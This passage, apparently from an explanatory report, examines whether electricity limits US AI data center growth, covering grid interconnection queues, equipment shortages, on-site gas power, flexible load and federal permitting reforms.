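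Most projects in the queue will never be built, so its length is a poor measure of the power shortage. Those that won't be built still lengthen the wait for the rest, because engineers have to study them too.

### How a power plant gets connected

Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. The best national statistics, including the five-year median, are for power plants. Delays for power plants affect data centers because utilities generally won't connect a large customer they can't reliably supply.

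The steps are similar on every major grid:

1. The developer applies to the grid operator and pays a deposit. Many operators also want proof that it has land to build on.
2. The operator carries out a system impact study. Its engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate what the necessary upgrades would cost.
3. The developer sees the bill and decides whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
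4. In a facilities study, engineers work out how to connect the plant physically. The developer receives a second estimate and decides again.
5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement.
6. The utility builds the upgrades, and the developer finishes the plant.

A withdrawal can force engineers to redo other developers' studies. Suppose the first plant in the queue needs a new power line, and engineers study the second plant assuming that line will exist. If the first developer drops out, nobody builds the line, and the engineers have to study the second plant again. Its developer may now have to pay for the line. In an extreme case reported by Works in Progress, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

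To reduce restudies, FERC told grid operators in 2023 to study projects in groups and to charge deposits and withdrawal penalties. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, from New Jersey to the Chicago area, began studying one such group in January 2024. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) lists 306 projects in the first phase, 216 in the second and 130 in the third. The system impact studies for these phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in total. Quartz (2026) cites an analysis by the research group RMI, which found that the average project that began operating on PJM's grid in 2025 had applied more than eight years earlier. Most of that time must have been spent waiting for studies to begin, redoing studies and building the projects.

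The queue held 2,061 GW of proposed plants and batteries at the end of 2025, down from almost 2,600 GW two years earlier, according to an American Public Power Association summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 national figures. Of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Even after signing an agreement, developers withdrew more than 40 percent. The median project took well over three years to reach an agreement and more than five to start operating.

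Waits have since begun to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from a company that tracks the queues, reports that plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Developers who withdrew did so after a median of 21 months, down from 35. The 2023 reform can explain the faster withdrawals better than the faster completions, because a typical plant completed in early 2026 joined the queue around 2021.

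A shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean more power. California's queue fell from 363 to 182 GW in three years, with the largest reductions in proposed batteries and wind farms, according to S&P Global (2026). Some of those projects were probably never serious, but others might have supplied electricity.

### The wait for large users

No comparable national median has emerged for data centers. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist say in *Large Load Reform* that developers in some regions must wait as long as seven years. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines their developers are counting on.

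Majkut and colleagues attribute the delays to study methods designed for power plants and for demand that grew slowly across many places. A single data center can now add as much demand as a city. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to show that their rules for such customers were adequate.

ERCOT used to study large electricity users one at a time. This worked for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but then 225 new requests arrived, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Each large project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, which led to the same expensive restudies that delay new power plants.

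In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a replacement, under which ERCOT studies all eligible users together. A data center in the first group, called Batch Zero, may receive all or part of the power its developer wants, or have to wait for a later group. ERCOT planned to announce these amounts in spring 2027. Developers would then have to put up money and prove that they control their sites. That fall, ERCOT would publish the list of necessary grid upgrades, which utilities would still have to build.

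On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). An audit could remove speculative projects, but serious developers also have to wait for it.

### Generation, transmission and equipment

When Kratsios and others say that AI needs more energy, they may mean that the country has too few power plants, too few lines to carry the power, or too little of the equipment that both require.

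How much power plants can supply when demand peaks is more informative than how many there are. CSIS's 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* notes that the maximum output of all US plants had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. In its planning, PJM counts 95 percent of a nuclear plant's maximum output, 84 percent of a coal plant's, 78 percent of a gas plant's, 34 percent of an onshore wind farm's and only 13 percent of a solar farm's. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

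CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that this "effective capacity" had not grown since 2010 and might have fallen. CSIS acknowledges that the calculation is rough, because other grid operators use different percentages. Still, it explains how a country can build many power plants and have little power to spare on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning.

Developers now want to build gas plants, which contribute more to meeting peak demand. Proposed gas capacity in the queue rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi. But the federal Energy Information Administration expected developers to add only 6.3 GW of gas capacity that year.

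Data centers also depend on transmission, because spare power in one region can't reach a data center in another if the lines between them are full. Wilson and colleagues report that US companies built 322 miles of high-voltage lines (345 kilovolts and above) in 2023 and 888 miles in 2024. A Department of Energy study from before the recent jump in demand forecasts estimated that the country needed about 5,000 miles a year. When lines fill up, grid operators have to run expensive plants near their customers while cheaper ones farther away sit idle. This and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before, according to Works in Progress.

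Even an approved and financed project may have to wait for equipment. Average waits for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the second quarter of 2025, a Wood Mackenzie survey found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that power plants need, Power Magazine reported. By May 2026, waits for high-capacity units were as long as four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026). Because that figure is a maximum and the earlier ones are averages, it doesn't prove that the typical wait has grown since the 2025 survey.

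Gas turbines are also scarce. In 2025 CSIS found that GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens had orders stretching past 2028. Builders can put up a gas plant in as little as a year, but a plant whose turbine was ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. The number of gas projects in the queue has risen sharply since, so a shorter wait is unlikely.

### Not enough power, or not enough access to it

CSIS argues that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, citing the shortage of effective capacity. If a region has no spare capacity at the peak, each new gigawatt of data center demand needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity there. CSIS also points to developers' preoccupation with "speed-to-power," the time until a site gets electricity. xAI, for instance, rented gas generators in Memphis that cost far more to run than a large power plant. In Northern Virginia,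 the world's largest data center market, waits for power had reached seven years.

Such spending shows that power is scarce, but chips may be scarcer. CSIS gives more direct evidence, stating that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. That agrees with what CNAS says about 2025, but not with what it says about 2026.

CSIS's argument implies that the US should build more power infrastructure and keep existing plants open in the meantime. When a coal plant closes, new plants must replace its output before they can serve data centers, so delaying the closure lets those plants serve new customers. CSIS therefore sees delayed coal retirements as useful in the short run, along with gas, solar and batteries. It wants faster permitting and better planning of transmission lines, and expects new nuclear reactors to contribute mainly after 2030.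 Much of this matches the administration's program, although CSIS gives solar power a larger role than Kratsios did at CES.

Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck, but blames the rules for connecting to the grid rather than an energy shortage. It argues that these rules keep customers from getting power that already exists or that developers are ready to build. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. The connection queue is first come, first served, regardless of how important a project is or how likely it is to be built.

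The essay proposes two main changes. Grid operators would auction places in a fast lane, so that developers with the most valuable and certain projects would pay to go first. They would also let power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished, provided the plants shut down when the lines are full. ERCOT already does this, calling it "connect and manage," and Texas connects plants about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Both changes cost little compared with building new lines, and regulators could make them without waiting for manufacturers to deliver equipment.

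CSIS and Works in Progress disagree mainly about the peak hours. Average US electricity use is about 60 percent of the peak, according to Wilson and colleagues, so much of the capacity is unused most of the time. But a data center that runs day and night also needs power in the worst hour of the year. Works in Progress concedes that a plant that connects early and must switch off when the grid is strained can't be relied on for that hour. Its reforms would therefore produce more electricity over the year without necessarily making room for a data center that requires constant service. They would help much more if data centers could cut their use in those hours.

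The essay's claim that there is no shortage also fits poorly with its own evidence that ERCOT expects to have too little power for the summer of 2028 and that PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025. Proposed plants also face obstacles other than the queue. Berkeley Lab counts 536 GW of them, more than a quarter of the total, that already have a draft or signed interconnection agreement, and an auction would not help those waiting for a transformer, a turbine or a loan.

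Works in Progress is more convincing on transmission. It cites a survey in which power developers named building transmission lines as the top cause of delay. Letting a plant connect early adds electricity at once if the plant is ready and only the grid upgrade is late. When a region lacks the capacity to meet peak demand, CSIS's remedy applies, and it takes years.

### Data centers growing faster than the grid

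Since 2000, power to data centers has risen by an average of 19 percent a year, while US grid capacity has grown by 2 percent, according to a November 2026 analysis by the insurance broker Howden (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Data centers took about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025. Howden estimated that to keep that share through 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources. Howden considers that unlikely.

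The comparison shows that data centers are taking a growing share of the grid, but not that they already need more capacity than the grid is adding, which also depends on the starting amounts. If data centers use 5 percent of the grid's capacity and grow by 19 percent, they need an extra 0.95 percent of its capacity in the first year, while the grid adds 2 percent. They would need the whole addition once their share reached about 10.5 percent. At these rates that would happen around 2030, but in practice the new capacity would fall short sooner because homes, factories and electric cars need some of it too.

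Howden's 58 percent figure also depends on holding data centers' share at 5 percent, which no physical limit requires. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use more than twice that share of US electricity by 2030.

The grid can grow faster than 2 percent a year. Electricity demand was almost flat for most of the period, so utilities had little reason to build. US electricity use grew by 8.5 percent a year in the 1950s and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, and the industry added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies and a coauthor of the utility forecast study, told Fortune that after 25 years of little growth utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure." They can presumably relearn it, but a data center developer who wants power in two years can't wait for that.

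## Powering data centers without waiting for the grid

A developer that can't wait years for a grid connection can build its own power plant or offer to use less power when the grid is strained. Both options cost money, but AI companies stand to lose far more by opening late. If they can pay to avoid the wait, a slow grid makes AI more expensive without slowing its growth much, and Kratsios's claim that infrastructure is the main constraint becomes much weaker.

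Epoch AI made this case in December 2025 in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an index of the group's work on the subject, gives the article's subtitle as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a later Epoch AI guide, sets out the reasoning:

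1. Decades of flat power generation don't prove that the US can't build. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have barely changed since the early 2000s, which suggests that supply kept up with demand.
2. Power is cheap next to chips. A company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even at a high price.
3. Companies can get expensive power quickly. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days by using gas turbines. Solar power, batteries and flexible use of the grid could supply more.
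4. The largest training runs don't need one enormous power plant. They could require 10 GW by 2030, and the largest US plant produces about 7 GW, but companies could train one model across several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable.

Ostrovsky concludes that US energy production will "probably" keep up with data centers. The third premise is much more open to dispute than the second, which is arithmetic.

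### What power costs next to everything else

A 1 GW data center uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours in a year, which cost about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price adds another $526 million.

The loans behind Anthropic's expansion came to roughly $34 billion per gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for sites. If the chips last five years and the buildings fifteen, they cost about $7.5 billion a year per gigawatt before interest. Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly total by about 7 percent. OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has a similar yearly cost. Works in Progress puts its total cost at well over $40 billion, or at least $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt over five years.

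Doubling the price of power is a reasonable approximation of what companies pay to avoid the grid. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, Fowlie (2026) cites estimates of $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour for grid power and $100 to $165 for on-site gas. Meta reportedly pays $140 to $160 under a ten-year contract for two gas plants at its Ohio campus. At the midpoints of those ranges, Meta would pay about $500 million a year more per gigawatt than it would for grid power.

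Opening a data center late costs its owner more than paying higher electricity prices. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs $550 million for a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the owner of a one-gigawatt data center loses about $1.4 billion a quarter, enough to cover the extra cost of doubled electricity prices for more than two and a half years.

In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) see far more money at stake. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and energy. They estimate that an AI developer can earn as much as $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models. An off-grid power plant for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, which the developer could recover in 20 days at that rate.

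That revenue figure is for the most profitable use of a chip. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by late spring 2026, so to average $100 billion per gigawatt, the company would have had to do everything, including training, on about half a gigawatt. But paying double for power is also justified at Carnegie's much lower figure.

The arithmetic shows what a company would pay, but not how much equipment is available. If manufacturers could make only a fixed number of generators, a rich company would get its power sooner, but another company would get it later, and the industry as a whole would gain nothing. For the industry to gain, high prices have to increase supply, and there is some evidence that they have. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

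### Gas turbines and engines

The industry calls on-site generation "behind-the-meter" power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. At many sites, the developer plans to rely on the plant only until the utility connects the data center, then keep the plant as backup or move it to the next site.

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis used its turbines as a bridge of this kind. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, and xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress.

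xAI chose a site for its next data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this moved air permitting from Shelby County, Tennessee, to Mississippi, where the turbines could run as "temporary" units for up to 12 months without a permit. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By June, satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

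Most developers can't quickly get the large, efficient turbines that utilities use, which are reportedly on back order into the 2030s. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a Goldman Sachs paper, argued that such backlogs made on-site plants a slower option than flexible use of the grid.

Developers have since avoided much of the backlog by buying smaller machines. Some are turbines derived from jet engines, and others are piston engines like those in trucks but much larger. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can supply over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, which presumably leaves enough to run the cooling and cover breakdowns. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis study, judge that developers overcame the turbine shortage far more easily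 than many had feared. A resale market has even begun to appear for turbines ordered by projects that later failed.

Small machines burn more gas per megawatt-hour and pollute more, which makes permits harder to get. Most plants of this type need a full review if they would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant in a year of running at full power. The review includes computer modeling of the effect on local air and a public comment period. Holbrook and colleagues warn that an air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states.

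xAI's speed therefore owed a good deal to exemptions for temporary equipment, and these have become less secure. Opponents are challenging Mississippi's decision in federal court. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that a federal emission standard covers all but the smallest turbines, even portable ones. Piston engines can still qualify for an exemption if they stay at a site for less than 12 months.

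Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after the turbines arrived. Meredith Fowlie, an energy economist, argues that such damage weakens the case for letting companies pay for speed. A company that gets six months ahead of its rivals wins profits they would have earned, while the public only gets the technology six months sooner. Pollution penalties that reflect only the damage won't stop a company that values speed so highly. New Jersey recently fined the data center company DataOne $1.1 million, which is less than a gigawatt data center spends on electricity in a day at $60 per megawatt-hour.

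Fowlie accepts that companies can bypass the grid, but questions whether they should at this cost to others. State governments, however, can stop them. Texas is on course to host more on-site power than any other state, partly because its permits are relatively easy to get. But according to Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Governor Greg Abbott's August audit froze air permits for data centers as well as grid connections. Developers in Texas could not avoid that freeze by going off-grid with gas.

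Gas plants also need fuel, and at least 90 percent of gas travels by pipeline, according to The Information. A site without a pipeline has to wait for one to be built or truck in compressed gas, which some suppliers offer as a stopgap.

Finally, an isolated plant has to provide the reliability that a grid gets from many plants. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for power between 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. Data centers traditionally aimed for 99.98 percent or more, which would be extremely expensive to reach with a private plant. AI companies have responded by accepting lower reliability. Many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself aim for only 99 percent and have no backup generators.

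Training is also difficult to power off-grid because its electricity use can fall from full load to nearly nothing in fractions of a second, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) describe in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*. On a large grid, other customers' steadier demand dilutes the swing, but an off-grid plant has no other customers, so it needs batteries or similar equipment to absorb it.

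### Fuel cells, solar and nuclear

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide. Google plans to use 900 megawatts of them in Wyoming. They have also become a fallback for projects that can't get permits for turbines or engines. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a Nebius data center in New Jersey both switched to fuel cells after permitting delays, according to Holbrook and colleagues. However, gas-powered fuel cells need a pipeline, as turbines do.

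Solar power needs no fuel, but panels produce nothing at night. In a sunny region, they average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a constant 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels. Running the data center through 14 hours of darkness and weak sun would take 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 3.5 GW of four-hour batteries, with no reserve for cloudy days. Fowlie notes that almost all the off-grid capacity under construction is gas, even in West Texas, where land is cheap and the sun is strong. Fowlie guesses that this is because gas is quicker to install and a solar farm is hard to move to another site.

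Nuclear power, which Kratsios promoted at CES, runs day and night without polluting the air. But CSIS expects new reactors to contribute mainly after 2030, so building data centers beside an existing plant is faster. Amazon's cloud division plans to draw 1,200 megawatts next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas under a 20-year contract, and to reach full power by 2032.

An arrangement like this adds no generation, and the power the data center uses is no longer available to other customers. Texas regulators therefore review deals with existing plants of any kind. The two deals they had approved by May 2026 require the data centers to cut their use or switch to backup power in an emergency, so that the plants can return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT.

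### Using the grid when it has power to spare

Those Texas conditions are a form of flexible load, in which a customer agrees to use less power during the few hours when the grid is strained. A data center that used less power during those hours could run on equipment that is otherwise idle, without requiring a new power plant.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand would fit under existing peaks. They added a constant load to a region's past hourly demand and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the existing peak. If a region's peak is 100 GW and developers add 5 GW of data centers, for example, the data centers can draw only 3 GW in an hour when everyone else uses 97 GW. Data centers have to cut back more often as a region adds more of them, so the researchers looked for the largest load that would lose no more than a chosen share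 of its yearly electricity.

Long and Lee report that the US grid could make room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual power use by 0.25 percent, equal to 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, and for 126 GW if they cut it by 1 percent. The average interruption would last between 1.7 and 2.5 hours, and the data centers could keep at least half their power in 88 percent of the affected hours. Varun Sivaram's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a middle case of 0.5 percent, which makes room for about 100 GW. Data centers would cut their use by an average of 25 percent for two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year.

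Even the study's lowest estimate exceeds the roughly 65 GW that Berkeley Lab's forecast implies data centers will add to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Flexibility is also cheap. Leaving chips and buildings that cost $7.5 billion a year idle for 0.25 percent of the time wastes about $19 million. Even if the data center earned $100 billion a year, it would lose $250 million in revenue, half of what Meta's premium for on-site gas would be for a gigawatt.

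AI work tolerates interruptions better than most computing. A training run can save its progress, stop, and resume later. Sending users' requests to another region adds little delay, since a signal takes about 170 milliseconds to travel from New York to Tokyo and a chatbot may need 20 seconds to write a long answer. A data center designed for 99 percent uptime already allows for 88 hours of outages a year, four times the shutdown in the study's lowest case.

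The national total overstates what any one developer can count on. A region may have spare power plants but no spare line to a particular site, which regional demand totals don't show. Some regions also lack enough capacity for their existing customers. PJM's auction for 2027 and 2028 secured reserves of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent. Flexible data centers wouldn't raise the peak there, but they would increase demand in the hours around it, leaving PJM with less spare capacity when a plant fails.

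Operators also need an earlier connection in return for being flexible, and Texas began to offer versions of this under rules that took effect in July 2026. A data center can connect at full size if, until the utility finishes the upgrades, it lets ERCOT reduce its power whenever lines are overloaded. A data center with its own new plant can connect if it caps what it takes from the grid, for example at 100 megawatts out of 1,000. But these options are part of Batch Zero, a group study that ERCOT delayed in August, so developers still have to wait for that study.

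Specialists disagree about how soon flexible load will matter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it could free up tens of gigawatts but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow it. They forecast more than 40 GW of on-site power by 2028. Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, considers that timeline a fantasy and expects flexible load to matter more over the next three to five years, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. Participants in this debate often have a commercial stake in it. Sivaram, for instance, founded a company that sells software for making data centers flexible. Ostrovsky, who cites the 76 GW estimate as a reason for optimism, admits that if flexibility were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

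### What companies built in 2026

The small amount of on-site power expected by late 2026 suggests that companies can't readily avoid waiting for the grid by paying for their own plants. Cleanview counted four data centers with their own plants that had opened in the 18 months to June, with 2 GW of capacity. xAI owned three quarters of that capacity. Cleanview expected the total to reach about 3 GW by the end of the year, as did Holbrook and colleagues.

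Plans have grown much faster than construction. Early in 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 56 GW of data centers that intended to build their own power. Fowlie reports that by October, Cleanview's tracker showed 90 GW of planned off-grid generation but only about 2 GW in operation. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders rather than announcements, and these had reached 75 GW by September. The orders are strong evidence that companies are serious, but they total 25 times the capacity that Holbrook and colleagues expected to be running at the end of the year.

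Most new data centers still relied on the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the US to add 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026, so on-site power could account for no more than a seventh of it. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that developers planned only 12 GW for the year and that nearly half of it faced delay or cancellation, though SemiAnalysis disputes such claims. Even if only 6 GW opened, the grid would still supply at least half of it.

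The record for 2026 therefore doesn't fully support either side. The grid was slow, yet it powered most of a large expansion, presumably because many developers had applied for connections years earlier. On-site generation worked but remained small. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect its role to grow, with the grid's spare capacity running out by 2027 and on-site plants powering more than half of new data centers from 2028. Cleanview estimates that on-site capacity will reach 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects run late, or 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant opens on time.

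In the longer term, demand could outgrow these workarounds. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would bring them to 500 GW, which would use more electricity than all US customers now buy. The on-site plants already on order could meet the projected demand in 2030 but not in 2035. Money might run out before power does, though, because at Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, growing from 50 GW to 500 GW could cost more than $22 trillion.

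The largest sites provide the best support for Epoch AI's argument. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, faster than the roughly 1.8-fold growth in the power that each year's new chips need. The richest companies have evidently been able to get power for their most important projects, though a record set by one site is weak evidence of what an ordinary developer can do.

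Stargate, the $500 billion data center program led by OpenAI and SoftBank, has had more mixed results. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running at a site with grid power in Abilene and six more US sites under construction. Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW by 2029. In September the off-grid campus in Shackelford County was about to open. But New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW on-site plant at the data center there, and Cleanview expected the data center to miss its 2027 opening date. OpenAI had committed more than $150 billion to the Shackelford and New Mexico sites together, so a lack of money did not hold up the pipeline.

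## Federal permits and rules as a cause of delay

A state official, not a federal agency, refused the New Mexico pipeline, using a power that a president can't easily take away. One of the administration's main remedies for slow construction is to speed up federal permits, and how much that helps depends partly on how many of the decisions that hold up data centers are federal.

### The pipeline across state land

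The data center, Project Jupiter, is a 2.45 GW campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, on the border with Texas and Mexico. Oracle is the tenant, and OpenAI is to use the computers. The campus's fuel cells need gas, which Energy Transfer planned to deliver through a new pipeline of nearly 18 miles. Part of the route crossed state trust land, which earns money for New Mexico's schools and other public institutions.

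Stephanie Garcia Richard, New Mexico's elected land commissioner, rejected the pipeline route in March 2026. Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider, and she refused again in July, according to Schulz (2026) in *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*. *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D’Ammassa, 2026) reports that she cited minimal revenue and environmental concerns. She also objected that the line would help the project's investors but not state lands, according to KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026).

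Garcia Richard was acting more like a landlord than a regulator, although Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) attributes the refusals to "state regulators." A regulator usually has to approve an application that meets the legal standards, whereas a landowner can turn down a poor offer. Her complaint about benefits resembles Kratsios's point at CES that communities need to gain something from a data center. More money or a different route might resolve her complaint, but a faster federal permit would not.

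The line's completion date slipped from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. By October, Oracle had sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning* (Prior, 2026). A force majeure clause can excuse a company from a contract when events outside its control keep it from performing.

Oracle was also considering bringing in gas by truck, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. Nexithon Technologies reports that Oracle had already done this for more than a year at a data center near Salt Lake City. The price alone would probably not deter Oracle. If pipeline gas costs $20 per megawatt-hour of electricity, trucked gas would add $526 million a year per gigawatt, about a tenth of what a year's delay would cost at the Carnegie Endowment's rate.

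The number of trucks is a bigger problem. If the fuel cells use 7 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour and each truck carries 400 million, the full campus would need more than 40 truckloads an hour. Trucks could therefore start up part of the campus but could hardly replace the pipeline.

Federal law lets a company with FERC's approval for an interstate gas pipeline go to court to take the land it needs from reluctant landowners. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this includes state-owned land. Pipelines that stay within one state generally fall outside FERC's authority. Where the power applies, it overrides a state rather than reducing federal permit requirements.

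### Who approves a data center

A private company building on private land deals mostly with local and state officials and with its utility. The exact list varies by state, but a typical large project needs most of the following:

| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, site plan and building permits | County or city | Almost always |
| Water, sewage and stormwater | Local utility and state agency | Almost always |
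| Air permit for backup generators or an on-site power plant | Usually a state or local agency, applying the federal Clean Air Act | Almost always |
| Electricity contract and rates | Utility, under a state commission | If it uses the grid |
| Grid study and transmission service | Utility and grid operator, under rules that FERC approves in most of the country | If it uses the grid |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | If the site has waters under federal protection |
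| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | If it needs federal land, substantial federal money or certain federal permits |

The last row refers to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Critics of permitting often single it out because the studies can take years and opponents can sue over them. But NEPA applies to decisions by federal agencies, and a developer using its own money to build on a former cornfield may never need such a decision.

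NEPA matters more for the power lines and pipelines that serve data centers, especially in the West, where the federal government owns much of the land. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines, but states approve the routes of most power lines, including those that cross several states, so one state can hold up the whole line. The federal government could speed up such lines by taking over approval of their routes, as it did long ago for gas pipelines, but that would mean more federal regulation.

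The federal government influences private data centers mainly through air permits and grid connections, the two rows in the middle of the table. State agencies issue air permits, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets many of the standards they apply. Utilities and grid operators connect customers, but mostly under rules that need FERC's approval. Changes to either set of rules can affect thousands of projects that never apply to a federal agency.

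### The July 2025 order on permits

Trump's order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. It also covers what they depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers, chips and certain kinds of power plant. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of these tests:

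- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center large enough to fit the order's definition passes the second test. The other tests matter for pipelines, power plants and component factories, which may add little electricity demand of their own.

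The order eases environmental review in two ways. First, it tells agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for qualifying projects. Categorical exclusions cover types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect, so agencies can approve them without a full study. Second, it treats federal loans, grants and tax incentives as too minor to require a NEPA review if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses them. The order presumes the agency has little control whenever the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. For example, a $4 billion federal loan guarantee for a $10 billion data center would not normally trigger a review. This second change does little for companies that aren't seeking federal aid.

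Qualifying projects can also get fast-track status under a 2015 law known as FAST-41. A federal council can publish a schedule for a project's reviews on a public website, then move eligible projects into a program that coordinates the agencies involved. The status makes delays visible and gives agencies deadlines, but it covers only federal reviews and doesn't guarantee approval.

Under other sections, the EPA is to change its rules on air, water and toxic substances to speed up permits "on Federal and non-Federal lands," which includes private sites. The Army is to consider a new general permit for work in wetlands and streams. The Departments of Energy and the Interior are to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases. For construction on the sites that Energy and the Interior choose, agencies are to do a single review, covering the next ten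 years, of how common activities affect endangered species, instead of reviewing each project separately.

Under the order, the Commerce Department must consult Kratsios in setting up loans, grants and other financial support, and agencies must report to him any existing funds that could help. The order gives no one authority over county zoning, state land or state utility commissions. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court if an agency misses a deadline.

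### What the agencies did

Agencies carried out parts of the order quickly. The day after Trump signed it, the Energy Department named four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force offered land on five bases. Trump's order replaced one in which President Biden had also directed agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers.

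Data centers on federal sites have a clear advantage because counties generally have little zoning power over federal land. But they still need electricity, and the Energy Department aimed to have them operating by the end of 2027, which would be too late to add to US compute in 2026.

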